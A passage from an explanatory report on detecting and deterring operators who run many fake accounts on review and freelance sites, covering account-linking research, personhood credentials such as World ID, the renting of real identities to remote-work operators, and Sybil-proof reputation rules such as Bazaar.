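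To find them, Zheng and colleagues first clustered the careless accounts, which review little except what someone pays them to. They used each cluster's activity to work out when it had run a campaign for each business. They then scored each account outside the clusters by how often it had posted during campaigns, giving busier periods more weight. An honest diner may happen to visit a restaurant during one campaign, but would rarely do so during a dozen.

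In 10.5 million reviews, the method found 566 Sybil communities, 21,871 ordinary Sybil accounts and 12,292 elite ones. Dianping's own filter had removed fewer than 34% of the fake reviews. The researchers checked the 1,000 most suspicious accounts by hand and judged 93.8% to be elite Sybils. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were no confessions to confirm it and the researchers were looking for the same patterns as the program. The approach is still promising for rented freelance accounts, which have genuine histories, as elite Sybils do. However, it would need some careless accounts to reveal the campaigns, and a careful manager may not have any.

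### From a group of accounts to an operator

Finding a group of suspicious accounts doesn't show whether one person runs all of them or five people run a few each. In *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems*, Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2018) tried to answer this with a system called Dolos. They studied freelancers whom app developers hire to post fake reviews on Google Play to raise an app's search rank. Each freelancer is an operator, and the accounts they use to post reviews are the Sybil identities. Developers often hire several freelancers for one app, so its fake reviews come from several operators.

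To collect known cases, the researchers contacted 100 freelancers on Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com who often bid on such jobs. The 23 most responsive each revealed between 22 and 86 Google Play accounts they controlled. To find more, the researchers built a co-activity graph of accounts that had reviewed the same apps and ran many random walks through it. Accounts that often appeared near each other in these walks received similar coordinates, which a classifier used to assign unlabelled accounts to the 23 freelancers, bringing the total to 2,664.

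It therefore matters how many of the 2,664 labels came from the freelancers themselves. According to the 2018 paper, they revealed 1,356 accounts, so the classifier supplied the other 49% of the labels. The later journal version gives 956, which would raise the classifier's share to 64%. Rahman and colleagues call the data a "gold standard" rather than ground truth because they could not be sure that the freelancers controlled every account they named, though they did check that each freelancer knew the private email address behind each account.

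**Splitting an app's reviewers into groups.** For each app, Dolos builds a co-activity graph of the accounts that reviewed it. Each edge is weighted by the number of apps both accounts reviewed. The researchers assumed that one freelancer's accounts have far more apps in common with each other than with another freelancer's accounts, based on 161 fake-review jobs on Upwork in which no two freelancers had won more than four jobs together.

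An algorithm called MCDense then looks for the *minimum cut*, the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the graph in two. A triangle is three accounts that are all connected to each other, and a graph's triangle density is its number of triangles divided by the number possible. MCDense makes the split if the whole graph has a triangle density below 0.5 and both parts are denser than the whole. It then repeats the test on each part, ignoring any group of fewer than five accounts.

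Suppose ten accounts form two groups of five. Every account has an edge to the four others in its group, a single edge joins the two groups, and all edges have equal weight. The minimum cut removes the joining edge, because separating any one account from its group would mean removing at least four edges.

- *The whole graph.* Ten accounts make 120 possible triangles. Each group contains ten triangles and the joining edge is part of none, so the density is 20/120, or 0.17.
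- *Each half.* Five accounts make ten possible triangles, and all ten are present, so the density is 1.

Both halves are denser than the whole, and 0.17 is below 0.5, so MCDense splits the graph and treats the halves as two operators. It does not split either half further because each has a density of 1, which is above the threshold.

The threshold of 0.5 comes from the same 23 freelancers, whose loosest group had a density just above it. Operators who keep their accounts further apart could fall below the threshold. The minimum of five accounts is an even bigger problem for remote work, because each worker in the cell Nisos watched ran no more than four personas. MCDense would miss these workers unless their personas were also connected to those of colleagues.

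**Working out who wrote the reviews.** To attach a name to each group, Dolos uses *stylometry*, the inference of who wrote a text from measurable writing habits. One app review is usually too short to reveal much, so Dolos joins all the reviews that a group posted for one app into a single text. The researchers used only texts with at least five reviews. Dolos then measures features such as average word length, the frequency of capital letters and punctuation marks, common pairs and triples of letters, the order of nouns and verbs, and misspellings. The best-performing classifier compared each new text with the most similar texts from the 23 known freelancers. To keep the test fair, the researchers trained each classifier without any reviews of the app they tested it on.

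Dolos identified the right freelancer for 1,608 of 1,690 texts, or 95%, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 23 people. Other standard classifiers scored from 88% down to less than 40%. But if operators write through an AI model, stylometry may measure the model's style instead of theirs.

Several features of the test made it easier than real detection. The true author was always one of 23 known freelancers, whereas a site would usually face operators it had never seen. The researchers chose the 640 apps with the highest share of reviews from these freelancers, who wrote at least 51% of all reviews in half of the apps. The classifier's labels also rest partly on the same shared reviews that MCDense later uses. Grouping accounts worked noticeably less well than naming the freelancer behind them. In just 381 of the 640 apps, MCDense put at least 90% of a freelancer's accounts into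 a single group for at least 90% of the freelancers involved.

Results outside the test set are more encouraging. The researchers ran Dolos on 13,087 randomly chosen apps and found suspicious groups in 1,056. Of these, 231 had at least one fully connected group, and 169 of the 231 had reviews from the 23 known freelancers. About a quarter of the reviews for the 231 apps copied the text of another account's review. Dolos hadn't used copying as a criterion, so this is fairly independent evidence that it found real fraud. Google had done little about the 2,664 accounts the researchers had collected, as 2,068 were still active more than a year later.

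### Asking the operators themselves

Hernandez and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested a successor called Detego by asking the people it accused. They recruited 16 more sellers of fake reviews, and each revealed ten Google Play accounts. An algorithm then tried to find five more accounts that the same person controlled. For each worker it considers the apps that the worker is known to have promoted, and it compares two numbers. The share of a suspect account's reviews that concern those apps is *q*. The share that would be expected from the apps' popularity is *P*. With a single set of apps, the score is:

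*q* ln(*q*/*P*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *P*))

If 40% of an account's reviews are for apps that should attract only 1% of reviews by chance, the score is about 1.18. If those apps are popular enough to attract 30% by chance, the score is only 0.02. In practice, the algorithm divides each worker's apps into several sets, and it assigns the account to the worker with the highest score. As in the example of the two shop builders, the score compares what was observed with what would be expected by chance.

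The researchers listed the new accounts in a questionnaire with five test accounts for which they already knew the answer. Participants who claimed an account had to supply its private email address and repeat a code sent to one of the accounts they had confirmed. Participants confirmed 70 of 77 predictions, or 91%. For three of the other seven, they said they couldn't remember. The true figure may be higher, since participants could deny an account but could hardly claim someone else's.

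This is the best validation in this line of research, because the answers came from the operators rather than another program. But it had only 16 participants, and the researchers had to approach 320 people to find them. The study also measured only precision. Participants said they controlled 211 accounts each on average, so finding five more is little evidence of how many the algorithm would miss.

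Detego can also test directly whether two accounts have the same owner, using 16 features such as the number of apps both reviewed, the gaps between their reviews and the differences in their ratings. Shared apps were among the strongest signs of a common owner, and ratings were the weakest. The pair test scored 96.7% on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, while Zheng and colleagues' method scored 84.1% on the same data.

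Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because about 79.5% of the pairs in the data shared an owner, and a program that always answered "same owner" would score about 89%. The pairs also all came from known sellers of fake reviews, whereas on a real labor site almost every pair is two unrelated and mostly honest people.

Operators could avoid Detego by dividing their accounts into separate sets and never using two sets on the same app. Hernandez and colleagues reply that this is expensive, because clients prefer accounts with a good reputation and an operator who uses each account less often earns less from it. Detection would then reduce the profits even of operators it never catches, which is probably the strongest argument for the approach. Detego also needs some known accounts to start from, and a freelance site could use the duplicate accounts it has already closed.

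### What could link accounts in a labor market

Dolos and Detego trace fake app reviews to the freelancers who sell them. The researchers did not test either system on freelancers' own duplicate profiles, which may not share a target the way review accounts do. A seller of fake reviews has to review the same app from dozens of accounts, because that is what the client is buying. An operator who wants to fill a client's shortlist similarly bids on one job from several accounts. But an operator who wants five separate salaries has no reason to send two personas to the same employer.

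A labor site would therefore need several kinds of edges:

| What two accounts share | Why an operator would share it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs they bid on | More places on the shortlist | Both do the same kind of work |
| Clients | A new persona replaces one that the client dismissed | A client recommended one worker to another client |
| Payment account | All the money ends up in one place | A family or a declared agency |
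| Devices and connections | Separate ones cost money and effort | A shared flat, office or VPN service |
| Code and portfolio pieces | Reusing old work saves time | Public templates, or the same AI tool |
| Endorsements and references | A new persona needs someone to vouch for it | Former colleagues |

Shared bids are the easiest of these to collect and possibly the least reliable. In the 161 Upwork jobs that Rahman and colleagues studied, some freelancers had bid on as many as 37 of the same jobs. The researchers treated them as separate people competing for the same work and report no check for shared operators. If they were separate, even an overlap of 37 jobs can occur without a shared operator in a narrow trade.

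Payment accounts are stronger evidence because the operator eventually has to collect the money. Facilitators weaken this evidence by receiving the pay in their own names and passing it on outside the site. Mutual endorsements, like those in the cell that Nisos watched, may be harder for the operator to replace. A new persona has no history, so it needs endorsements, and buying them from strangers is slower and riskier than using another persona.

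Combining several kinds of links between accounts helps rule out most innocent explanations. Two flatmates may share an internet connection, but are unlikely to also share a payment account, a set of old code samples and a referee. Declared agencies remain an exception, so the site has to check its records of them before treating a group of linked accounts as suspicious.

All of this assumes that one company can see both accounts. If an operator keeps one persona on each of ten sites, no site can link them unless the sites compare records. Device and payment details are private, so outside researchers have had to work with public reviews and bids. The sites that hold the better data rarely publish results.

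## The case for verifying a unique person, and the trade in real identities

Every method of linking accounts relies on the accounts having something in common, and a careful operator may leave very little. Verifying that each account belongs to a different person would avoid this problem. If a site allows each living person one account and can enforce the rule, an operator with forty flawless personas can still open only one account. The quality of the photographs and writing would no longer matter, because the site would only have to check whether the person already has an account.

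The rule would also make bans last, because a banned operator could not simply switch to another persona the way the workers Nisos studied did.

Adler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that AI strengthens this case. AI can imitate a person's writing, face, voice and browsing habits, but they point out that it can't appear in person or forge a strong cryptographic signature. A defence built on those two limits should stay effective longer than one that looks for signs of AI, which get fainter with every new model. The cryptographic claim needs regular rechecking, though, because it is about what AI could do in 2024.

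### What a site checks when it verifies a worker

Companies use the word "verified" for three different checks: that an identity document is genuine, that the live face on a camera matches the document's photograph, or that the person has no other account. The first two compare a worker only with that worker's own papers, so an operator who passes them once may pass them again under another name. The uniqueness check compares a worker with everyone else on the site, so it is the only one that limits how many accounts an operator can hold.

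The operator who ran 21 personas had forged American documents for five of them, all with the same face. The operator might have passed a face check every time, because the face on camera was the face in the document.

According to Heiner, a member of the security research group SEAL Intel, Upwork has workers hold an identity document next to their face. This checks the document and the face, but it can't show whether the same person has already signed up with a different document.

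Searching for duplicates is also harder than matching one face to one photograph, because every comparison adds a chance of error. A program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million would be excellent for comparing a worker with a single passport. On a site with five million accounts, it would produce about five false matches for every honest newcomer. Comparing document numbers avoids this problem, but it can miss duplicates when a person with two nationalities uses two passports or a forger invents a number.

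A uniqueness check is also of little use without the other two. A search for duplicates might find no matches among the blended faces used by the team that produced personas in bulk. The site first has to establish that a living person is behind each face, which is why the strictest schemes require people to appear in person at least once.

### How a personhood credential works

A *personhood credential* is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person with only one such credential from its issuer, without revealing who the person is. It lets a site count people without collecting their passports.

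To enrol, a person applies to an issuer, such as a government office or a company. The issuer needs evidence of something that happened offline, though not necessarily that day. Adler and colleagues would accept a passport, because its owner had to complete in-person steps to get it. The issuer then checks whether the person already has a credential. For example, a tax authority could issue one credential per tax number and keep a list of the numbers it has used.

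**Use.** In a typical version, the person's phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When the person joins a freelance site, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name:

pseudonym = hash(secret, site name)

The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the pseudonym comes from one of the secrets the issuer has signed, without revealing which one. If the person tries to open a second account, the phone calculates the same pseudonym and the site refuses the request. The formula includes the site's name, so the person has a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't tell that they share a member. The issuer can't tell either, even if it shares its records with both. A site that wants to allow three accounts per person can include a number from 1 to 3 in the formula.

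**Revocation and recovery.** Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication, so that a stolen or sold one eventually stops working. Lost phones are a harder problem. If the issuer cancels the old credential and signs a new secret, every site treats the holder as a new user. An honest worker would lose years of reviews, and a banned operator could come back by reporting a lost phone. The issuer can avoid this by helping people recover the same secret, but then someone has to store information that can be traced to them.

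Adler and colleagues oppose having a single issuer because it could misuse its power over who takes part in online life. They prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. A person can then open one account on a site for each issuer the site accepts. This gives an operator a reason to collect a credential from every issuer, though an honest worker will probably get only one.

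Later work fills in some of the cryptography. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes SyRA, a scheme that turns an existing identity into one pseudonym per context. Porcelli's own design uses the digital identity wallets that European Union governments have to provide. A wallet proves to a single issuer that it holds government identity data, and the issuer returns *k* anonymous tokens, which expire after a fixed period. If a website accepts several issuers, one person can appear there as at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … different visitors in that period. For example, three issuers that each give five tokens would allow up to 15. The tokens are less suited to a freelance site, which has to recognise the same worker next month, than to a news site that wants to keep out undeclared bots.

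All these designs limit a person to one account per service, but an operator who wants twenty remote salaries applies to twenty employers. Each employer would see a valid credential it had never seen before. To find out that the twenty employees are one person, the employers would have to compare names or documents, which the unlinkable pseudonyms are meant to make unnecessary. Such a credential could therefore help a large freelance site much more than an employer hiring one programmer.

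### What exists at the end of 2026

The largest scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, and World uses a code calculated from the iris to check that the person has not enrolled before, according to a company description quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. World counts about 18 million verified people, roughly one in 450 worldwide. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World made its identity app widely available in October, but people still have to visit an Orb to get its Proof of Human.

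*World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) describes an April upgrade that added account recovery and replaceable credential keys. At the same time, the dating app Tinder was expanding its use of World ID in the United States. By October, World was also offering tools to banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

European governments already keep records of their residents, which makes it easier for them to verify that each person is unique. Every EU member state has to offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and the identity data in it must be unique within that country. The wallets still don't give a site an anonymous way to enforce one account per person. Porcelli explains that the current specification requires a wallet to let its user hold several pseudonyms at one site and delete them,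 so a person could discard one and return as someone new. A limit is planned, but no wallet has one yet. A freelance site could ask the wallet for the worker's identity data and check for duplicates itself, but the worker would no longer be anonymous to the site.

No large freelance or hiring platform appears to use a personhood credential yet. The closest example is Hivework, a prototype its developers presented through ETHGlobal, an organizer of programming contests. Hivework would use World ID to check each worker at sign-up and again with every proposal. The evidence on how these credentials would perform in a labor market therefore comes from other kinds of verification and from one blockchain experiment.

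### Forged people and borrowed people

The same team's pass rate of just over 40%, from GitLab's leaked database, is one of the few public measures of how often forged personas pass verification. Even if a site rejects about 60% of forgeries, the team could try again with another persona. If attempts are independent, the team needs an average of 2.5 attempts to get one verified persona and has a 78% chance of getting at least one in three attempts.

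The figure may not apply to banks, because GitLab describes the team using fake passports to seek enhanced verification on professional networking sites, which may be easier to fool. The passports came from an illicit service that American authorities disrupted in August 2025. GitLab does not describe a uniqueness check, so the figure can't show how one would perform. It does show that some widely used checks were letting in people who did not exist, a problem that better document and liveness checks could fix.

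Better checks don't solve the problem of a real person who agrees to take them for someone else. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026) describes operators who pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, and verify false identities. Some facilitators lend social media or professional networking accounts with years of genuine history. Others take drug tests or submit fingerprints. A fingerprint is about as strong a biometric as an employer is likely to request, but the check fails here because the fingerprint belongs to a real, unique person who won't do the job.

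The FBI says operators are turning to facilitators partly because detection has improved. If so, the earlier checks worked, and operators responded by switching from forged identities to borrowed ones. The notice gives no count of facilitators, so the extent of this shift is unclear.

Heiner uses documents and messages that operators left in online storage to describe how the recruitment works on freelance sites. A recruiter offers someone a share of the income from freelance projects, often using a prepared script. The recruit opens an account, passes the identity check in person, and hands over access. The recruit usually gets 20% of the earnings and the operator keeps the rest. The practice seems to have become common in 2024. Many recruits were in Ukraine or the Philippines and appeared to have low incomes, and recruiters also approached people through disability websites. Some recruits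 didn't understand what they were joining.

In one of Heiner's cases, Upwork blocked a Ukrainian recruit's account for excessive activity after the operator had worked at least 19 hours. The recruit was a real person with real identity documents, and Upwork noticed the problem only because of the account's activity.

One of GitLab's cases suggests the opposite. The operator in Moscow and a colleague were willing to recruit people who would only look after a laptop, without lending an identity or joining meetings. GitLab concludes that technical controls, such as checks on where a connection comes from, may have been a bigger obstacle than identity checks. This conclusion rests on one chat log from March 2025, and the operator already had a facilitator in Hong Kong who shared an identity. It fits the FBI's account if identity checks were still easy to pass in early 2025 and got harder later.

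When a delivery rider lends an account to a friend for free, there is no payment to trace, but a selfie check during a shift would show the wrong face because the friend is carrying the phone. A remote worker using someone else's account can pass the same check by leaving the phone with the account's owner, who takes the selfie at home.

### What a verified identity has cost

The trade is much older than generative AI. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues examined 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com between 2004 and April 2011 and classified 3,120 as requests for verified accounts on other websites. Two thirds of these were for Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Demand rose sharply after Craigslist introduced phone verification for some advertisements in March 2008. When the researchers asked for bids, sellers wanted $3 to $6 per Craigslist account, while phone-verified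 Gmail accounts sold for about 25 cents. Phone verification made Craigslist much more expensive to abuse, but people kept selling verified accounts.

An iris scan is far harder to produce in bulk than a phone number, but it hasn't always cost much more to buy. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* reported a Chinese outlet's claim that people were buying Worldcoin credentials for as little as $30. That lowest reported price is about seven times the typical Craigslist bid twelve years earlier, without adjusting for inflation. According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, buyers in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, were getting scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya. Worldcoin said its main concern was verified IDs sold through third-party apps, and announced countermeasures.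 EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* covers a later accusation that the black market continues. None of these reports gives the number of credentials sold.

The best data come from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and tried to give each person one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. The puzzles kept bots out throughout the period the paper covers, and because everyone solved them at once, hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Simultaneous testing is also one of the conditions in Douceur's proof.

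Idena also defended against account sales by locking up 20% of each account's rewards. Anyone who held the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which cancelled the account. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's payment, then withdraw the locked rewards and leave the buyer with nothing. The defence worked because few people would buy an account on those terms.

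Operators instead paid participants to show up and solve the puzzles, and controlled the keys themselves. Some participants never knew their account had a key. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and the largest three controlled about 19%. One operator in Indonesia had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

The reason is financial. The median reward was $14 for about fifteen minutes of work, including setup. At the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, fifteen minutes of work paid about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An operator could pay well above the local rate and keep nearly all of the reward.

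This is the strongest evidence against relying on uniqueness alone. Idena's check ensured, as its designers intended, that almost every account had a different person behind it, yet one operator still held over a thousand accounts. However, transfers on the blockchain look the same whether an operator exploits people or friends share the work, so some of the 23 entities may have been genuine cooperatives. The study is otherwise quite credible, since Idena's founder co-wrote it and had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

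### Comparing generated and rented personas

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes a useful measure of such schemes, the cost to an attacker of each additional identity. Ideally, the first identity would be free and a second would be impossible to buy.

An operator who generates *n* personas spends roughly *F* + *nc*/*p*, where *F* is the cost of building the software, *c* is the cost of one verification attempt and *p* is the chance that an attempt passes. AI pushes *c* towards zero. If each persona needs a willing person, the operator spends *n*(*r* + *sE*), where *r* is the cost of recruiting someone, *s* is that person's share and *E* is what the persona earns. AI can help write the recruiting messages, but it doesn't lower the share people want for the use of their names.

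As an illustration, take twenty personas that each earn $1,000 a month. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and 40% succeed, while recruiting a person costs $200 and that person takes Heiner's 20%. Leaving out the software and the cost of doing the work, the first year looks like this:

| | Generated | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting twenty verified personas | $500 | $4,000 |
| Share paid to the people | $0 | $48,000 |
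| Left from $240,000 in earnings | $239,500 | $188,000 |

Renting costs about a hundred times as much, but the operator still keeps 78% of the income. A percentage fee is a weak deterrent because the operator pays it only when a persona succeeds. Renting may also increase the operator's income, since the FBI reports that facilitators help operators hold more jobs at once.

The result is very different when each identity earns little. On Dianping, the Chinese review site, a fake review from a beginner's account paid about 30 cents. An operator would need to post a hundred reviews to recover the price of a $30 credential, and the site might well close the account first. Verification should therefore work well against an operator who needs hundreds of accounts for votes, reviews or very small tasks, but much less well against one who wants five programming salaries.

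### Making identities harder to rent

The simplest reply is for a site to keep checking people after it admits them. The FBI recommends verifying identity throughout employment. According to a release on Business Wire, World's video-call check with Zoom compares the signed image from a person's enrolment, a live selfie and the video that others on the call see. If all three match, the person on screen is the one who enrolled. This is a good defence against deepfakes and operators who take the call without the enrolled person, but it doesn't detect a facilitator who attends the meeting while someone else does the work.

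How often and how predictably the checks happen matters a lot. Idena's checks were regular, so operators could schedule their people. If a site required face checks at random times during the working day, the facilitator would have to stay available for hours instead of fifteen minutes. That would be expensive for an operator who rents identities from Americans, but at the Indonesian wage in the Idena study, a full day would cost less than $6.

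Another reply is to tie the credential to a device. European wallets already do this by requiring the phone to prove that it holds the right key. A lender then can't just send over a password and has to hand over the phone or respond to each request. Operators have some practice with this, because they already pay people to keep employers' laptops at home while the operators control them from abroad. The FBI has seen them move to more homes with fewer laptops in each, so that losing one home does less damage. Device binding still helps, because it forces the operator to use remote-control tools that an employer can look for.

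Letting people recover their credentials also makes a sale risky for the buyer, because the seller of a World ID may be able to return to an Orb and have it reissued, which would cancel the buyer's copy. But someone who lends out their ID for regular payments has no reason to do this, as Idena's experience shows.

Some defenders would rather punish the people who lend their identities. The FBI warns that such help is illegal, and a site with a reliable uniqueness check could ban a lender for life. Porcelli adds that even without a penalty, a lender in a strict one-account system can't use the site while the renter does. A ban or loss of access is most likely to deter people who want to do freelance work themselves. The great many people who never planned to use Upwork lose nothing from a lifetime ban. Legal penalties also have little effect on someone who lives abroad or doesn't understand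 the arrangement, and the operators the FBI describes deliberately look for people in financial trouble.

A better argument, and probably the best reply, is that every facilitator is a potential witness. Unlike a generated persona, a facilitator can go to the police, get bored or demand more money. If each facilitator has a 5% chance of exposing the arrangement in a given year, an operator with four has a 19% chance of at least one exposure, and an operator with twenty has a 64% chance. One exposure doesn't reveal the operator's other accounts unless they share other traces, so the argument is strongest when a site also links accounts.

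*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that identity-based guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it. It also notes that identity-based systems restrict the creation of identities but do much less to limit how influence builds up afterwards.

### Privacy and exclusion

The most common objection is that verification requires people to give up something they can't replace, since a worker can change a stolen password but not an iris. Ohlhaver and colleagues worry that someone with leaked iris data and a way to fool the Orb could take over another person's credential. By default, World stores a code instead of the image, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects to paying people for scans at all, and sees Worldcoin's payments as part of a wider market where companies buy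 personal data to build AI systems. Payment also attracts the people who are most likely to sell the credential afterwards.

Defenders of personhood credentials answer that the realistic alternative is worse. Adler and colleagues expect that sites under pressure from AI-driven fraud will otherwise demand passports and selfies from everyone, leaving each site with a store of documents worth stealing. With a credential, only the issuer sees the evidence. In Porcelli's design, a government that also runs the issuer would learn who enrolled and how often they collected tokens, but not which sites they visited. The government could still shut someone out by revoking the identity data in their wallet. Freelancers would gain less privacy than people who post on social media, because a site that pays them usually needs their name and bank details anyway. A credential would mainly protect them from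 having their records combined across sites.

The objection that verification excludes people is harder to answer. European wallets serve residents of the European Union, while many freelancers live in India, Kenya or the Philippines. People must reach an Orb to verify with World. A site could accept enough issuers that nearly everyone can qualify with at least one, but each added issuer gives an operator another possible account.

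Strict checks can create demand for other people's identities, which they are supposed to prevent. The black market that AlgorithmWatch described exists largely because sites treat workers differently depending on where they live. A site that tightened its checks without changing who may work there would make European and North American identities more valuable and give their owners more reason to lend them.

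## The case for limiting what extra identities can gain

Linking and verification both try to identify who is behind an account. Many designers of reputation systems would rather remove the incentive to open extra accounts. They argue that an operator opens forty accounts to gain something one account can't provide, such as a clean record after a bad review or favorable reviews from the other thirty-nine. If a site changes its rules so that extra accounts bring no benefit, it no longer has to find them. A reputation rule is *Sybil-proof* if creating extra identities never improves one's standing.

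Under this approach the site accuses nobody, so two flatmates who share an internet connection keep their accounts. It also doesn't need passports or iris scans. Better AI doesn't obviously weaken the approach, because the score depends on how much money honest clients have paid, and a flawless photograph or charming proposal adds nothing to it.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

The simplest use of an extra identity is to replace one with a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to work out how much this harms everyone else. In the model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full record of every name. In each round, a fraction α of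 the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives.

If names are permanent, the players can cooperate almost all the time by treating newcomers well and cheating only against someone who misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated well again as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten that everyone will stop cooperating after a single offence. This works in theory, but one malicious visitor, or one person who presses the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole market.

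A sturdier convention is for newcomers to *pay their dues* by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. A player who cheats and then starts again under a new name therefore loses about as much as the cheating could gain. Suppose a tenth of the players leave in each round (α = 0.1), so the average player stays for ten rounds. Established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the average payoff falls from 1 point per round to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

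The 5% loss falls mainly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick also prove that, in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable convention does noticeably better. A site where people can change names freely therefore can't solve the problem by asking its users to be more welcoming to newcomers.

Newcomers' dues take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. People who traded playing cards online expected the newcomer to send their card first. A new freelancer probably has to charge low prices and wait a long time for the first reply. These dues may have risen now that clients rely more on reputation and less on proposals.

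An entry fee would make the dues explicit, and an operator with twenty personas would have to pay it twenty times. But money matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich players who care about a dollar a hundredth as much as poor players do. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so it takes a fee of more than 100 to deter the rich. A poor player expects only about 10 points from an average stay and won't pay 100 to join. A lower fee would let the poor in but wouldn't deter the rich. The site could share the fees among its members, but people who stay only briefly would still lose money, and others might stay just to collect a share.

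Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one identifier per *arena*, a site or group of sites treated as one community. An intermediary would guarantee this without learning which identifier belongs to whom, much as the issuer of a personhood credential does. People could still use throwaway names, but others would treat those names with suspicion. In the model, this scheme restores nearly full cooperation without any dues. But it brings back the problem of people lending their identities, so designers who want to avoid identity checks need a different approach.

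### Why a score that is the same for everyone can be copied

An operator's extra identities can also praise each other. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* reputation rule can prevent this. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, so swapping participants' names changes nothing. Star averages and counts of completed jobs are symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

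An operator can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the network of ratings. Suppose an operator ranks 40th on a site with 1,000 members and creates a fake double of every member. Each client's double gives each worker's double the same stars that the client gave the worker, so the site now contains two identical networks. A symmetric rule has to give the top worker's double the same score as the top worker, so the operator moves from 40th place to a tie for first. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

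The theorem doesn't apply if a site measures reputation from a particular starting point, such as the client who is about to hire someone. As with SybilGuard, the fake network may be huge, but few attack edges lead into it. One such measure is *maximum flow*, the most value that can pass through a network from one node to another, given the capacity of each edge. The capacity of the attack edges limits the flow from the client to the fake identities, however much capacity the operator adds between those identities.

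How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker wants a higher score or a higher rank. A rule is *value-sybilproof* if extra identities can't raise the attacker's score, and *rank-sybilproof* if they can't help the attacker overtake anyone. Loiseau states that maximum flow is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof.

An attacker can overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose $5 of a client's trust reaches the attacker. The rival receives $3 of trust directly and another $4 through the attacker, who once vouched for them. The rival scores 7 and the attacker 5. The attacker then splits into two unlinked identities, one that receives the client's trust and one that keeps the link to the rival. The attacker still scores 5, but the rival drops to 3.

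PathRank, a rule that scores people by the shortest chain of trust from the client, protects both score and rank. Anyone who could break the shortest path to a rival is on that path, so they are already closer to the client and rank higher than the rival. But PathRank uses only one chain for each person, so it discards a lot of evidence that could help the client choose a worker.

Even a rule that passes both tests may not be enough for a freelance site. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the two definitions apply to each identity's score separately, while an attacker may care about the total. If $5 of trust reaches the attacker, the attacker can place twenty identities behind that link, and maximum flow gives each of them a score of 5. An operator who wants to fill a client's shortlist needs exactly this, several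 decent scores rather than one excellent one. (Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as protecting rank, which the example of the rival contradicts.)

### How Bazaar makes identities share their trust

In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove presented a way to limit the total that one person can gain from extra identities, at least for payments. They designed the system for marketplaces such as eBay, where one person had opened 260 accounts, invented positive feedback for them and stolen more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

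Bazaar links two accounts once they have completed a successful sale, and the link's capacity is the total value of their sales. When someone is about to buy, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller. If it is less than the price, the marketplace flags the sale as possibly fraudulent. Otherwise the sale goes ahead, and the marketplace puts trust equal to the price on hold along the paths that connect the two accounts. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

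- *Positive.* The marketplace releases the trust and adds a direct link between buyer and seller worth the price.
- *Neutral, or none before the deadline.* It releases the trust and adds nothing.
- *Negative.* It removes the trust permanently.

Twenty identities that share a single $5 link can each show a score of 5. But once one of them sells something for $5, the other nineteen drop to 0 until the buyer responds, and they stay there if the buyer complains. A group of fraudsters can therefore steal no more than the value of the successful trade they have done with honest people. The marketplace doesn't have to know which accounts belong together, and honest sellers may open as many as they like.

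Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of sales in five categories on eBay's British site, about 8.9 million purchases by 3.2 million users. Bazaar would have flagged over £164,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback, while rarely interfering with honest users. Judging by the average price, all the purchases together were worth roughly £125 million. Most of that trade was presumably honest, and negative feedback doesn't always mean fraud, so we can infer little from the £164,000 about the share of fraud that Bazaar would catch.

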